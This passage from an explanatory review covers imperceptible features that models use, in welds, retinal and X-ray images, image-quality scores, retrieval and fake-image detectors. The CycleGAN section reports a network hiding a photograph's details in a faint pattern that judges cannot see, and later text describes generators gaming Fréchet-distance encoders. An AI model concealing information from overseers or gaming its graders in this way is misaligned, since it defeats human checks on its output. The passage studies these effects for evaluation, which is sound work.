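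Buckner's second example is the ripple that appears when a sum of smooth waves approximates a sudden jump. The same effect causes faint ripples beside outlines after sharp-edged filtering. The ripple reliably shows where the jump is but distorts the signal's value nearby. In a heartbeat recording, it might help someone measure the rhythm, but it could lead to serious mistakes if someone used the voltage to calibrate a pacemaker. Whether a pattern counts as an error can therefore depend on what it is used for.

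Buckner takes seriously the possibility that some non-robust features are real patterns beyond human perception, and he does not show that non-robust features are artefacts. Some animals, for example, have four types of colour receptor and can see contrasts in a bird's plumage that most people cannot. He argues that discarding a predictive feature has a downside, but that using it without knowing its origin is dangerous.

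He is mainly concerned with artefacts that networks create, but compression and resizing traces fit the same description. They are reproducible and can predict a picture's subject, but they come from the equipment and software rather than the subject.

#### Comparing training methods

Buckner recommends detecting artefacts by *triangulation*, which means applying several quite different methods to the same data and giving more credence to features that all of them find. Similarly, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, tested features across several training methods. They made one set of pictures containing mainly the non-robust features of an ordinary supervised classifier, and another containing mainly the features of a robust one. They then trained encoders on these pictures in four ways: with labels, by matching altered copies of a picture, by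 filling in hidden patches, and by removing noise. For each encoder, they divided a linear probe's accuracy by the accuracy the probe reached when the encoder had trained on ordinary pictures.

On CIFAR-10, the worst of the four ratios was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. On a second dataset, non-robust features scored 0.645 with encoders trained with labels, but only 0.141 with encoders trained to remove noise. Perturbations transferred well between architectures but poorly between training methods. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one training method and not truly useful.

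The results show that usefulness depends on the training method, but the conclusion goes further than they support. A low ratio can mean that the information is absent, or that the training method did not lead the encoder to learn it. Training an encoder to fill in hidden patches puts little weight on reproducing faint patterns, and training it to match altered copies of an input teaches it to ignore whatever the alterations disturb. These encoders might also miss a real sign of a weak weld if it were that faint.

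### Four tests for an evaluator

These accounts predict different results when an evaluator changes the model, the setting, the source of truth or the processing. In the weld example, suppose the night shift makes more weak welds and also uses a different camera. The model might then be responding to the metal or to the camera.

**Does the feature help a separately trained model?** The evaluator trains several copies from new starting weights and checks whether they flag the same 50 welds. If they don't, the flags probably reflect a flaw in one model. If they do, the feature comes from the training data, but it may still be a trace left by the camera, since every copy learned from the same photographs. The evaluator then tries other architectures and training methods, though if those models don't flag the same welds, that is weaker evidence of a flaw. By this standard, many of the failures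 that Zhang and colleagues attribute to non-robust features in unaltered photographs look specific to one model, since different architectures mostly failed on different pictures.

Perturbations can be checked with less work. Crawford and colleagues altered perturbed pictures with the random crops, flips, rotations and colour changes used in the classifier's training. Ordinary perturbations still produced the intended wrong answer 95% of the time. Perturbations designed to affect only one model produced it 4% of the time, and the classifier usually returned to the right answer. The check works only if the model was trained with such alterations.

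**Does the feature still work at a different site, on a different device or at a later time?** The evaluator tests the model on welds from another factory, another camera or a later month. The evaluator should look only at welds that seem sound to the judges, and check whether the ones the model flags are still weaker than the rest. Accuracy across all welds could stay high because of visible defects, even if the hidden feature had stopped working. If the flagged welds are still weaker, the feature is unlikely to be an artifact of one particular camera. If they are not, it may have been such an artifact, or the second factory may use a different metal in which weakness leaves other marks.

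**Does the feature agree with an independent measurement?** In this example, the factory measures the strength of welds by pulling them apart. The measurement should not depend on the photographs, the model or the judges, and the technicians should not know which welds the model flagged. They should also test some welds that both the model and the judges passed. If 40 of the 50 flagged welds break too easily, compared with 2 of 50 passed welds, the feature clearly predicts weakness. If the two groups break equally often, the judges were right to see nothing wrong with the flagged welds.

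Passing this test does not show where the information comes from. A model that recognises the night-shift camera would also pass, because the night shift makes more weak welds.

**Does the feature still predict when processing is equalised?** Saving all the photographs in one format may leave traces of earlier processing in place, or erase a faint pattern that came from the metal. Photographing the same welds with both cameras is a better test. If the model flags the same welds in both sets of photographs, it is using something in the metal or its surface. If the flags depend on the camera instead, it is using a trace left by the camera or its processing.

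The table shows what to expect in the clearest cases.

| Origin of the feature | Separately trained model | New site or device | Independent measurement | Equal processing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw in one set of weights | does not use it | no longer predicts | no agreement beyond chance | does not predict |
| Trace of a camera or software | uses it if trained on the same data | usually stops predicting | agrees while the link lasts | stops predicting |
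| Artefact of a type of network | similar networks use it | may still predict | may agree | may still predict |
| Property of the object | uses it if its training allows | predicts if the relation holds there | agrees | still predicts |

Superposition has no row in the table because it describes how a network stores features, and packed features may or may not be informative. Testing it against the account of Ilyas and colleagues would require reducing the packing in a real network without changing the training data. If interference between packed features is the main cause of the network's vulnerability, the network should become much harder to fool. If the main cause is that fragile features predict the label, the network should keep using them and remain vulnerable.

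The most awkward case for an evaluator is a feature that agrees with the independent measurement but stops predicting it once all the images are processed the same way. Suppose a model flags welds based on traces left by the night shift's camera, and the night shift makes weaker welds. The flags are worth acting on for now, since the flagged welds really are weaker. But the model is detecting the camera rather than anything in the metal, so its flags will fail without any visible sign when the night shift gets a new camera.

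## Medical images in which models find what experts cannot see

Medical images are well suited to studying features that people cannot perceive, because the judges are experts and hospital records contain facts that those experts cannot read from the image. Researchers can therefore check a model's answer against the records even when no expert could have given that answer from the image.

### Sex from photographs of the retina

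Ophthalmologists photograph the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, to look for disease, but they are not trained to tell a man's retina from a woman's. In 2018, Poplin and colleagues used about 1.8 million retinal photographs to train a network to do this. *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method* (Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues, 2023) lists the network's AUC as 0.97, which means that when given one photograph of a man's retina and one of a woman's, it gives the man's the higher "male" score 97% of the time. Poplin and colleagues also predicted age, smoking, blood pressure, body mass index and a measure of long-term blood sugar from retinal photographs.

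The result on sex holds up reasonably well elsewhere. *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* describes a model that clinicians without coding experience trained on 84,743 photographs from the UK Biobank. The model was right 86.5% of the time on other Biobank photographs and 78.6% on 252 photographs from an eye hospital. Disease probably explains much of the drop, since at the hospital the model was right for 85.4% of healthy eyes but only 69.4% of eyes with disease in the fovea, the part of the retina that gives the sharpest vision.

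Delavari and colleagues also asked 26 ophthalmologists to tell a man's eye from a woman's in 100 pairs of photographs each, with no time limit. They were right 51.6% of the time, and 31 people with no experience of such photographs were right 52.0% of the time. Neither score differed significantly from guessing. The ophthalmologists' figures give a 90% confidence interval of about 49% to 54%, so they would also pass a test of equivalence to guessing with a limit of 55%.

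Poplin's network would get about 97% on a test of this kind, although its photographs were different.

A network could also predict sex from differences in which diseases men and women have, so Delavari and colleagues used only healthy eyes. In later work on diabetic eye disease, the same group matched men and women on age, ethnicity, blood sugar and disease severity, according to the Centre for Brain Health's *Specialized AI could elevate diabetes related blindness risk prevention*.

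### Race from X-rays and scans

In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race. They define race as a social, political and legal category, so a network can predict it without having found anything biological. The table gives the AUC for identifying Black patients.

| Images | Tested on the same collection | Tested on another collection |
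|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 0.94–0.99 | 0.96–0.98 |
| Chest CT scans | 0.96 | 0.87–0.90 |
| Neck X-rays | 0.92 | not reported |
| Mammograms | 0.81 | not reported |

The researchers then checked whether the networks could be inferring race from some other difference between patients. Body mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, diagnoses with at most 0.61, and age, sex, disease and body size together with about 0.65. The networks identified race just as well when the chest X-rays showed no disease.

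A network trained on data with the same mix of diseases in every racial group reached only 0.75, which fits less well with the other checks. Balancing a dataset usually means discarding patients, so a smaller training set may account for part of the drop, but disease may also matter more than those checks suggest.

#### Filtering and other damage

To locate the information, Gichoya and colleagues removed parts of the X-rays:

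- With a low-pass filter, performance fell substantially only at a diameter of about ten, which leaves patterns of up to five cycles across the picture.
- With a high-pass filter, performance stayed high up to a diameter of 100. That filter removes patterns of up to 50 cycles, including most of the band that people use to recognise objects in ordinary photographs.
- At 160 by 160 pixels or more, the AUC was above 0.95. Even at 4 by 4 pixels it was better than chance.
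- Adding noise reduced it to 0.74–0.80, and blurring reduced it to 0.64–0.72.
- When the researchers divided the picture into nine squares, removing any one of them made little difference. In most cases, a single square was almost as good as the whole picture.

The researchers trained new networks on the filtered X-rays, so the filtering results show where information about race is available, but not which part of it the original networks used. The information is in so many places that no simple filter removes it. If an evaluator filters out one frequency band and performance doesn't change, that band may still have contained information about race.

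#### What radiologists can see

The evidence that experts cannot see what models find is much weaker for race than for retinal images. Gichoya and colleagues report that radiologists widely believe they cannot identify race from medical images. The researchers, including the radiologists among them, could not even tell that the most heavily filtered pictures were X-rays. But they list no experiment in which radiologists tried to identify a patient's race.

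Other papers differ in how firmly they state the claim. The preprint, *Reading Race* (2021), said that clinical experts cannot easily identify race from medical images. Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, call race imperceptible to radiologists. Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023), in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, say more cautiously that radiologists are neither trained for the task nor proven capable of it. Untrained radiologists probably would not come close to 0.97, but a two-choice test like the one for ophthalmologists would measure how far below it they are.

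### How much of the race result researchers can explain

Part of the explanation is how hospitals take X-rays. For a standard chest X-ray, the patient stands and the beam passes from back to front. If a patient is too ill to stand, staff usually bring a portable machine to the bed, and the beam passes from front to back. The beam's direction is therefore a clue to how ill the patient is. *Projection-Related Bias in the Detection of Thoracic Abnormalities* found that, among 112,104 chest X-rays, front-to-back images had higher odds of several recorded abnormalities. The odds of consolidation, in which fluid or other material fills part of the lung, were more than three times as high.

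If one racial group has more bedside X-rays than another, a network can use the view to help predict race. Sutariya and Petersen cite *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (Lotter, 2024) for the finding that technical settings, such as the view, contribute substantially to a network's ability to recognise race. According to the paper's full title, mitigating these factors also reduced a bias towards missing disease.

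This weakens one of Gichoya and colleagues' arguments. They reasoned that two of their collections came from hospitals that presumably imaged all patients the same way, whatever their race. They also took the good results at other hospitals as evidence against local differences in imaging. But if several hospitals take bedside X-rays of one group more often, a network that relies on the X-ray view will work at all of them. Testing at a new site can reveal that a network relies on such imaging differences only if the new site does not share them.

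Burns and colleagues looked for a simpler cue. They kept only the number of pixels of each shade of grey in each X-ray, which removed all shapes from the data. From these counts, their best model distinguished Black patients from all others with an AUC of 0.77. That figure comes from pooling several hospitals with different proportions of Black patients, so part of it may come from the model recognising the hospital. Within single collections, the best result was 0.74. When they limited the data to one scanner model and one patient weight category, their best models reached only 0.65–0.68.

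They also trained networks on complete X-rays from one scanner model while holding the tube voltage and exposure nearly constant. The AUC was 0.99 with or without these controls, so scanner model, voltage and exposure cannot be the main explanation, at least in that collection. They did not control for the view.

Acquisition settings and the overall distribution of greys both contain some information about race, but nobody has identified what lets a network reach an AUC of 0.99 when the scanner and its settings stay the same. The unexplained part is large, since an AUC of 0.74 corresponds to a $d'$ of about 0.9 and an AUC of 0.99 to about 3.3.

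### Whether diagnostic models use race

These networks were trained to predict race. A network trained to diagnose disease may retain less information about race, and may not use what it retains.

Sutariya and Petersen trained a network to recognise diseases in chest X-rays, froze it, and trained a simple classifier to predict patients' race from the network's embeddings. They tried three kinds of preprocessing and tested the results on X-rays from another hospital. The last column gives the average difference in diagnostic AUC between racial groups.

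| Preprocessing | AUC for race | AUC for disease | Difference between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.623 | 0.742 | 0.078 |
| Local contrast adjustment | 0.624 | 0.738 | 0.071 |
| Cropping to a box around the lungs | 0.593 | 0.738 | 0.068 |
| Hiding everything outside the lungs | 0.566 | 0.696 | 0.079 |

Even without preprocessing, the diagnostic network retained far less information about race than a network trained to predict race could learn. Cropping the images removed some of that information with little loss in diagnostic performance. On new patients from the original hospital, however, cropping did not reduce the information about race, and the difference between groups was slightly larger with cropping than without it.

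Removing information about race did not reliably reduce the difference between groups. Hiding everything outside the lungs removed the most information, yet the difference stayed about the same. The difference was slightly smaller with adjusted contrast, even though that adjustment removed no information about race.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, tested the same question more directly on 230,697 X-rays from one hospital. They trained linear classifiers to detect ten findings, such as fluid around the lungs, from the embeddings of six image models, four trained on everyday pictures and two on medical ones. They then subtracted the part of each embedding that a linear formula could predict from a patient characteristic such as race, retrained the classifiers and measured how much the AUC fell.

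| Patient characteristic | AUC for predicting it from the embedding | Average fall in AUC for the findings after removing it |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.94 | less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.77 | 0.018 |

Heart failure was harder to predict than race, but removing it did about twelve times as much damage. A characteristic's importance depended mainly on how strongly it was associated with the finding. Heart failure, for example, often causes fluid to collect in and around the lungs.

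The classifiers' AUC still differed between racial groups by 0.069 on average. Removing race together with related heart conditions did not narrow this gap. Kim and colleagues link the gap to differences in how common the findings are in each group.

The study measures only what a linear classifier uses. After the subtraction, a small non-linear network could still predict race with an AUC of 0.91, so a more complex diagnostic model might use information that the test missed. When the researchers removed five characteristics with a non-linear method, race and sex still mattered least but had a small effect.

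### Fragile patterns in scans and tissue slides

Race and sex are in the patient's record, so researchers can test for them. Models may also use patterns that nobody has named. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (April 2026) tests five public datasets for non-robust features, which predict the right label but can be reversed by a small perturbation. The datasets cover tissue slides, chest X-rays, CT slices of organs, breast ultrasound, and cross-sectional scans of the retina.

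The researchers repeated the random-label version of Ilyas and colleagues' relabelling experiment, with perturbations of up to 4/255. The network trained on the relabelled images still classified ordinary test images far better than chance. Its balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for each category) was 59% on tissue slides, where guessing gives 11%, and 82% on the pneumonia X-rays, where guessing gives 50%.

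These figures probably overstate what the fragile patterns can do by themselves. Visible features can leak into the random-label version, as Goh showed for everyday photographs, and the experiments did not include the shifted-label version, which guards against this. The paper also says the altered images would look unchanged to a specialist, but it reports no test of specialists. A pathologist could see little in a tissue slide at 32 by 32 pixels anyway.

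The researchers also trained robust networks, which rely less on such patterns, and compared them with ordinary ones. They tested both on clean images and on images with artificial damage such as noise, blur, altered contrast and JPEG compression:

| Balanced accuracy | Clean | Damaged |
|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides, ordinary network | 88.6% | 24.9% |
| Tissue slides, robust network | 76.1% | 45.8% |
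| Retinal scans, ordinary network | 82.9% | 27.7% |
| Retinal scans, robust network | 72.6% | 60.9% |

In these two datasets, robust training lowered performance on clean images by 10 to 12 percentage points but raised it on damaged images by 21 to 33. On the pneumonia X-rays, however, robust training did not give the best result for damaged images.

A hospital that always uses the same equipment might prefer the ordinary network, while one that expects image quality to vary might prefer the robust one. These figures don't reliably predict how either network would perform at another hospital, because the researchers damaged the original test images instead of collecting images from a new source. They also note that training ordinary networks on damaged images might narrow the gap.

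### Why reviewing one image at a time misses the problem

By May 2024, US regulators had approved 882 medical devices that use AI, 671 of them for radiology, according to MIT's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased*. A clinician checking such a device can judge whether the model's answer fits the visible signs of disease in an X-ray, but cannot tell from the X-ray and the answer whether the model used the patient's race, the hospital or the scanner.

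*AI pitfalls and what not to do* cites models for detecting pneumonia and COVID-19 that had learned to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from. If one hospital treats more severe cases, recognising it helps a model predict disease. The clinician sees mostly right answers and has no reason to suspect that the model is relying on the hospital.

Error rates over many images can reveal differences in a model's performance that no single image shows. Suppose a model misses 10% of pneumonias in one group of patients and 20% in another. A clinician who sees ten pneumonias from each group can expect the model to miss one in the first and two in the second, a difference that could easily be chance. With 1,000 pneumonias from each group, the expected misses are 100 and 200, a difference of more than six standard errors.

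*Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* examines how often models wrongly classify patients as healthy, which can leave them untreated. According to Gichoya and colleagues' summary of that work, the models made this error more often for Black patients and women than for White patients and men.

*Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI* (2025) used the same method to compare results by mammogram angle and scanner type. In one dataset, sensitivity, the share of cancers the model found, was 6.35% lower for images taken at an angle than for images taken from above. It was also significantly lower for one type of scanner. A second dataset showed no significant difference between the angles, so a hospital needs to run this check on its own patients.

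A difference in error rates between groups does not show what caused it. Patients in one group may be older or have conditions that are harder to detect, and Sutariya and Petersen note that racial differences in missed disease tend to disappear after researchers account for age, sex and the mix of diseases. A model can also use race and still have equal error rates, because the effects of using it can cancel out. An evaluator who finds a difference can compare similar patients from each group, or remove the suspected information and test again, as Kim and colleagues did.

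All of these comparisons require records of each patient's group and scanner. Gichoya and colleagues recommend including self-reported race in medical datasets where possible. Deleting race labels to make a model "colour-blind" would leave racial information in the images while removing the data needed to check whether error rates differ by race.

### Teaching people to see what a network uses

If researchers can work out what a hidden feature looks like, they may be able to teach judges to recognise it. Delavari and colleagues tried this with sex and the retina, in four steps:

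1. They trained a network on 3,306 photographs. On new photographs from two sources, it reached AUCs of 0.66 and 0.73.
2. They looked at maps of the areas that most influenced its answers, and at photographs that software had altered to make the network's "male" or "female" response stronger. From these they wrote down 14 possible differences, such as more prominent blood vessels in men.
3. They measured all 14 in 100 photographs that the network had not seen. Nine showed a significant difference.
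4. They measured those nine again in another 400 photographs, and five held up.

In men, the network of blood vessels was longer on average and had more branches and junctions. Vessels also covered more of the upper outer part of the retina. The area around the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, was darker.

The fourth step was necessary because small samples exaggerate the effects that researchers select from them. The difference in the number of branches was 1.07 standard deviations in the first 100 photographs but only 0.27 in the next 400.

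The ophthalmologists and the inexperienced participants then received about 15 minutes of training. They saw a short presentation on the differences and practised on 50 pairs, with the right answer shown after each. Without feedback, they then repeated the 100-pair test:

| Group | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 26 ophthalmologists | 51.6% | 65.9% |
| 31 people without experience | 52.0% | 66.2% |

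The ophthalmologists had no advantage before or after training, despite their years of looking at retinas. Anyone can see vessels and dark areas, so the judges initially failed at least partly because no one had explained what to look for.

After training, people did about as well as the network that had supplied the hints, but much worse than Poplin's network. The five differences therefore explain only a modest part of what a network trained on far more photographs can learn. The experiment also cannot show how much the explanation helped, because no group practised with feedback alone. The two groups scored similarly, so if a feature is easy to describe, an evaluator may gain more from giving judges 15 minutes of instruction than from hiring more experienced ones.

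### Processing scans to reveal lesions in multiple sclerosis

Software can also change an image so that people can see a feature without special training. Multiple sclerosis damages both the brain's white matter and its cortex, the outer layer of grey matter. Doctors can see the white matter damage on ordinary MRI scans of living patients, but they usually cannot see the cortical damage, which pathologists have found in patients' brains after death.

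SciTechDaily reports that a July 2026 study by Dwyer and colleagues recovered such lesions from existing scans. An MRI examination produces several images of the brain, each showing different properties of the tissue. A lesion too faint to see in any single image can still cause a consistent pattern of small differences between the images. Dwyer and colleagues combined several methods of comparing the images, including some that use generative AI.

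A simpler method from the same university shows how this can work. *Dura mater enhancement on 3T MRI is associated with cortical lesion burden* lists the ratio of two kinds of MRI image, T1 and T2, among its methods for counting lesions in the cortex. Suppose a lesion makes a spot 5% darker in the T1 image and 5% brighter in the T2 image (invented figures). The ratio falls to 0.95/1.05 of its normal value, a drop of almost 10%. If the scanner brightens a region by the same proportion in both images, the ratio does not change.

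Dwyer and colleagues applied their methods to scans from more than 700 participants in a clinical trial of the drug ocrelizumab. They detected more than 11,000 lesions in the cortex, about 15 to 20 per patient. Genentech, which makes the drug, paid for part of the work and contributed scientists.

The tissue is good evidence that lesions exist in the cortex, but the report describes no comparison between the lesions this method marked and tissue from the same brains. Such a comparison is important because generative AI can produce plausible detail that was not in the original scan. Researchers could scan donated brains, have the software mark the lesions, and then have pathologists who have not seen the marks examine the same places. The pathologists would also need to examine unmarked tissue to count the lesions the method missed. Scans of healthy volunteers would provide a false-alarm rate.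 Without such checks, the total of 11,000 is little evidence of accuracy, since software that often marked healthy tissue would also report a high total.

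## Judging generated images, generated text and training data

People also judge what models produce, for example when they rate generated pictures or approve text for training. Another model often processes that output next, such as a search engine that ranks the picture or a new model that trains on the text. Two outputs that look equally good to a human judge can affect that model differently.

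### A map that contained the photograph

An early example came from CycleGAN, a method for translating pictures from one style to another without matched pairs. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, trained it on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. One network, $F$, turns a photograph $x$ into a map, and another, $G$, turns a map $y$ into a photograph. Two further networks check that the results look like real maps and photographs. Training also penalises the system for

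$$\lVert G(F(x)) - x \rVert + \lVert F(G(y)) - y \rVert,$$

so that a picture translated there and back should match the original. The hope was that $F$ would then have to keep the photograph's content in the map.

The rebuilt photographs were suspiciously accurate. One white roof had a pattern of black dots, which came back in the right places even though the map showed that area as plain grey. Maps leave out roof colours and individual trees, so many photographs fit the same map, and no network could pick the right one from what the map visibly shows.

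When the researchers raised the contrast in areas of the map that looked empty, they found a faint, fine pattern that a real map did not have. Adding random noise to the map with a standard deviation of 3 brightness levels out of 256 disrupted the rebuilt photograph almost as much as stronger noise did. Saving the map as a JPEG destroyed the reconstruction, but noise that varied smoothly over a few pixels did little harm. The network had evidently stored most of the photograph's details in the fine pattern.

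Chu and colleagues call the pattern nearly imperceptible but did not test this on people. A judge would correctly conclude that the map looks like a map and that the two photographs match. Judges would also have no reason to doubt that the visible map preserved the photograph's content, but the match does not show that it did.

The researchers also found that they could make $G$ produce almost any aerial photograph by adding a faint signal to nearly any map, and that the signal needed became weaker as training went on. This was an unintended effect of training, which rewarded $F$ for whatever made $G$ succeed, while $G$ became more sensitive to it. The same can happen whenever one network trains against the response of another, which is now a common way to improve image generators.

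### The Fréchet distance

Researchers usually grade an image generator with an automatic score. *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026) describes the Fréchet Inception distance, or FID, as the most popular one, and notes that people often use it without examining its limits. It compares a set of generated pictures with a set of real ones:

1. Resize every picture to 299 by 299 pixels.
2. Give each one to Inception-v3, an older image classifier, and keep its embedding of 2,048 numbers.
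3. For each set, compute the average embedding $\mu$ and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together.
4. Compute the distance between the two sets, where the hats mark the generated pictures and Tr adds up a matrix's diagonal:

$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu - \hat{\mu} \rVert^2 + \text{Tr}\big(\Sigma + \hat{\Sigma} - 2(\Sigma \hat{\Sigma})^{1/2}\big).$$

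If the embedding were a single number, this would reduce to $(\mu - \hat\mu)^2 + (\sigma - \hat\sigma)^2$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. For example, if real pictures had an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, and generated pictures had an average of 6 and a standard deviation of 1, the score would be 2, where lower is better.

No step asks whether a person could see the difference. Since embeddings retain traces of compression and resizing, such traces can move the score. Parmar, Zhang and Zhu (2021), in *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation*, measured by how much. They took photographs of faces, shrank them with a method that first smooths away detail too fine for the smaller size, and used the result as the reference set:

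| Pictures compared with the reference set | FID |
|---|---|
| The same photographs, resized with another method that smooths | 0.64 |
| The same photographs, resized with PyTorch's default method | 4.36 |
| The same photographs, shrunk by dropping pixels | 7.43 |
| Generated faces, resized like the reference set | 2.98 |
| Generated faces, resized with PyTorch's default method | 7.45 |

Real photographs therefore scored worse than generated ones when only the resizing method differed. People can see the effect of resizing if they enlarge the small versions, where hair and glasses look noisier, but a judge who rates the full-size pictures never sees those versions.

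Compression had a larger effect. When Parmar and colleagues saved 256-pixel faces as JPEGs at quality 75, the FID between the compressed and uncompressed photographs was about 21. A good generator of the time scored around 3 on such faces, and competing methods typically differed by less than 1. The researchers call the compressed pictures perceptually indistinguishable from the originals, based on a signal-to-noise ratio rather than a test on people. Their claim is plausible because people in the flicker experiment described earlier noticed compression only once quality fell to about 48, on average.

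Compression can also improve the score. One generator was trained on church photographs that had been saved as JPEGs at quality 75. It reproduced some of the compression marks but not all, and saving its pictures as JPEGs at quality 87 lowered its FID from 4.00 to 3.48. Someone who read only the scores would conclude that the generator had got better, but a judge who saw no improvement in the pictures would be right.

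#### Where the score departs from human ratings

*Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics* (Stein, Cresswell and colleagues, 2023) reports 207,000 judgments from more than 1,000 paid participants on pictures from 41 generators. Participants saw one picture at a time and said whether it was real or generated. The researchers scored each generator by the share of wrong answers, so 50% would mean people could not tell its pictures from photographs.

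Outside CIFAR-10, a dataset of very small photographs, the researchers found no strong relationship between FID and how often people made errors. If FID measured realism, people would make more errors as FID fell. Diffusion models, which build a picture by removing noise step by step, fooled people most often on three of the four datasets. Yet they often ranked below generative adversarial networks (GANs) on FID. GANs are an older kind of generator, trained against a network that detects fakes.

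One cause is the encoder, Inception-v3, which was trained to sort pictures into the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, none of which is faces. Stein and colleagues mapped which areas of a face photograph most influenced the distance and found that they were typically not part of the face. Replacing Inception-v3 with the self-supervised encoder DINOv2 brought the distance much closer to people's ratings, but some disagreements remained. People misjudged 25% of the pictures from one face generator and 16% of those from another, yet the DINOv2 distance was much worse for the first (436 against 240).

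When people and a score disagree, the score is not necessarily wrong, because people who rate single pictures cannot assess everything that matters about a generator. One diffusion model has a setting that makes each picture fit its category more closely. When this was turned up, people mistook its pictures for real ones more often, but the pictures became repetitive. A diversity measure that estimates how many distinct pictures there are among 100 of one category gave 5.6 at the higher setting, 14.2 at the lower setting and 15.9 for real photographs. The researchers also found that most of the generators trained on CIFAR-10 had copied some training pictures exactly. A judge who calls such a copy real is right about its realism but cannot know that the generator memorised it. Neither repetition nor copying explained why FID penalised diffusion models, so the researchers' criticism of the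 encoder still holds.

#### Practice in 2026

Newer papers combine several encoders to avoid relying on one. *Unifying Distributional Training for One-Step Visual Generation* (2026) computes the Fréchet distance with six encoders, including Inception-v3, DINOv2 and CLIP, divides each distance by the distance for real photographs held out from training, and averages the six results. A score of 1 means that the generated pictures are as close to the training photographs as the held-out ones are. *Sphere Encoder 2* (October 2026) prioritises this average over FID because the average does not depend on Inception-v3 alone.

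Averaging across encoders helps compensate for the blind spots of any one encoder, but it helps less with differences in file processing, because many encoders respond to those. Parmar and colleagues warned that any score computed from resized or compressed pictures would have the same problem.

Some developers now train generators to reduce the Fréchet distance directly, as in *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (2026). The distance is no longer an independent measure of these generators' quality, and CycleGAN shows how one network can meet a training target by adding faint patterns that another network detects. *Unifying Distributional Training for One-Step Visual Generation* guards against this by training the generator against three encoders and reporting results on both those and three others not used in training. This would expose patterns that affect only the training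 encoders, but not patterns that affect all six.

*Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* also reports human preferences. Voters saw two grids of nine pictures, without the models' names and in random left-right order, and chose the one with higher visual fidelity or declared a tie. Unlike a single picture, a grid gives people some chance of noticing repetition, but Stein and colleagues object to judging pictures in sets because one bad picture can decide the vote.

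### Search systems that prefer generated pictures

A retrieval model is a simple automatic grader that scores each picture on how well it fits a text, and a search engine shows the highest-scoring pictures first. Xu, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Invisible Relevance Bias*, asked whether these models score generated pictures and photographs equally. A fair comparison requires pairs of images that fit the text equally well, and most of their effort went into making them.

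The researchers started with two collections of photographs that had five captions each. A language model merged each photograph's captions into one description, and an image generator made several pictures from it. The researchers kept the picture whose CLIP embedding was closest to the photograph's. To check the pairs, they tested retrieval models on photographs and generated pictures in separate collections, and the models found generated pictures about as easily as photographs. Five people also compared the pictures in each pair. They judged the photograph more relevant to the caption in 46% of cases, the generated picture in 14%, and neither in 40%. The figures for the second collection were similar.

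The researchers then mixed both kinds and searched with the original captions. The table shows how often each half of the right pair came first in one of the collections:

| Retrieval model | Photograph first | Generated picture first |
|---|---|---|
| FLAVA | 8.9% | 61.3% |
| NAAF | 21.9% | 27.8% |
| VSE | 26.4% | 32.0% |
| ViLT | 28.6% | 32.7% |
| ALIGN | 35.8% | 41.6% |
| BEIT-3 | 39.8% | 39.8% |

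Five of the six models preferred the generated picture, although people more often preferred the photograph. The preference was very large for FLAVA, modest for most of the others and absent for BEIT-3 in the top-ranked position. On the second collection, NAAF also showed almost no preference.

The people judged relevance correctly, and their answers rule out the explanation that the generated pictures fit the captions better. Xu and colleagues call the bias invisible, but their test does not establish this, because they asked people which picture was more relevant, not whether they could see a difference. The generator worked from a description that included the search query, so its pictures may show little beyond what the caption mentions, while photographs contain clutter. People could see such a difference and still not consider it a reason to prefer the generated picture.

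To find the cause, the researchers trained a version of one model that no longer favoured generated pictures, and recorded how this changed the embeddings of those pictures. The change was similar for pictures of very different things. When they added the reverse of this change to the original model's embeddings of photographs, the model ranked the photographs first more often than the generated pictures. This shows that a roughly common direction in the embedding can account for the preference. The result is less informative about the pictures, because the researchers derived the direction by comparing a biased and an unbiased model, and the direction does not show which pixels produce it.

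Mixing generated pictures into the training data strengthened the preference for them. Search results are a source of training data, so the researchers warn of a cycle in which generated pictures become ever more prominent. *Generative Ghost* (2025) found a similar preference for generated videos across several generators and retrieval models. That preference was stronger when the generator had been given part of the real video.

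### Detectors that learned compression

People and software also try to tell generated pictures from photographs. In the datasets described earlier, the photographs were JPEGs and the generated pictures were PNGs, so a detector could learn the file format instead. Grommelt and colleagues showed that this had happened. Compressing generated pictures made detectors classify them as real, but the compression might have destroyed genuine marks of the generator. The researchers therefore tested a detector on photographs of faces that had never been JPEGs, which contain no such marks. It classified 80.5% of them as real before JPEG compression, 94.8% after compression at quality 95, and 100% at quality 60.

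The detectors also relied on image size. Each generator makes pictures of fixed dimensions, and the detectors did worse on photographs of similar dimensions. The researchers then retrained them on photographs and generated pictures with the same JPEG quality, similar sizes and equal numbers of each subject. With less than a quarter of the training data, average accuracy across eight generators, most of them new to the detector, rose from 71.7% to 82.7% for one type of network and from 74.1% to 85.8% for another. Accuracy fell by about 7 points on one generator whose pictures were the same size as those in the training set, which suggests that the earlier result for that generator was inflated.

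*Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) found that all the photographs in one of its test collections shared one set of JPEG compression settings and all the generated pictures shared another, so software could separate the two groups perfectly without reading any pixels. One detector had an AUC of 0.996 on that collection, but the paper concludes that nobody can say how much of that score came from signs that the pictures were generated.

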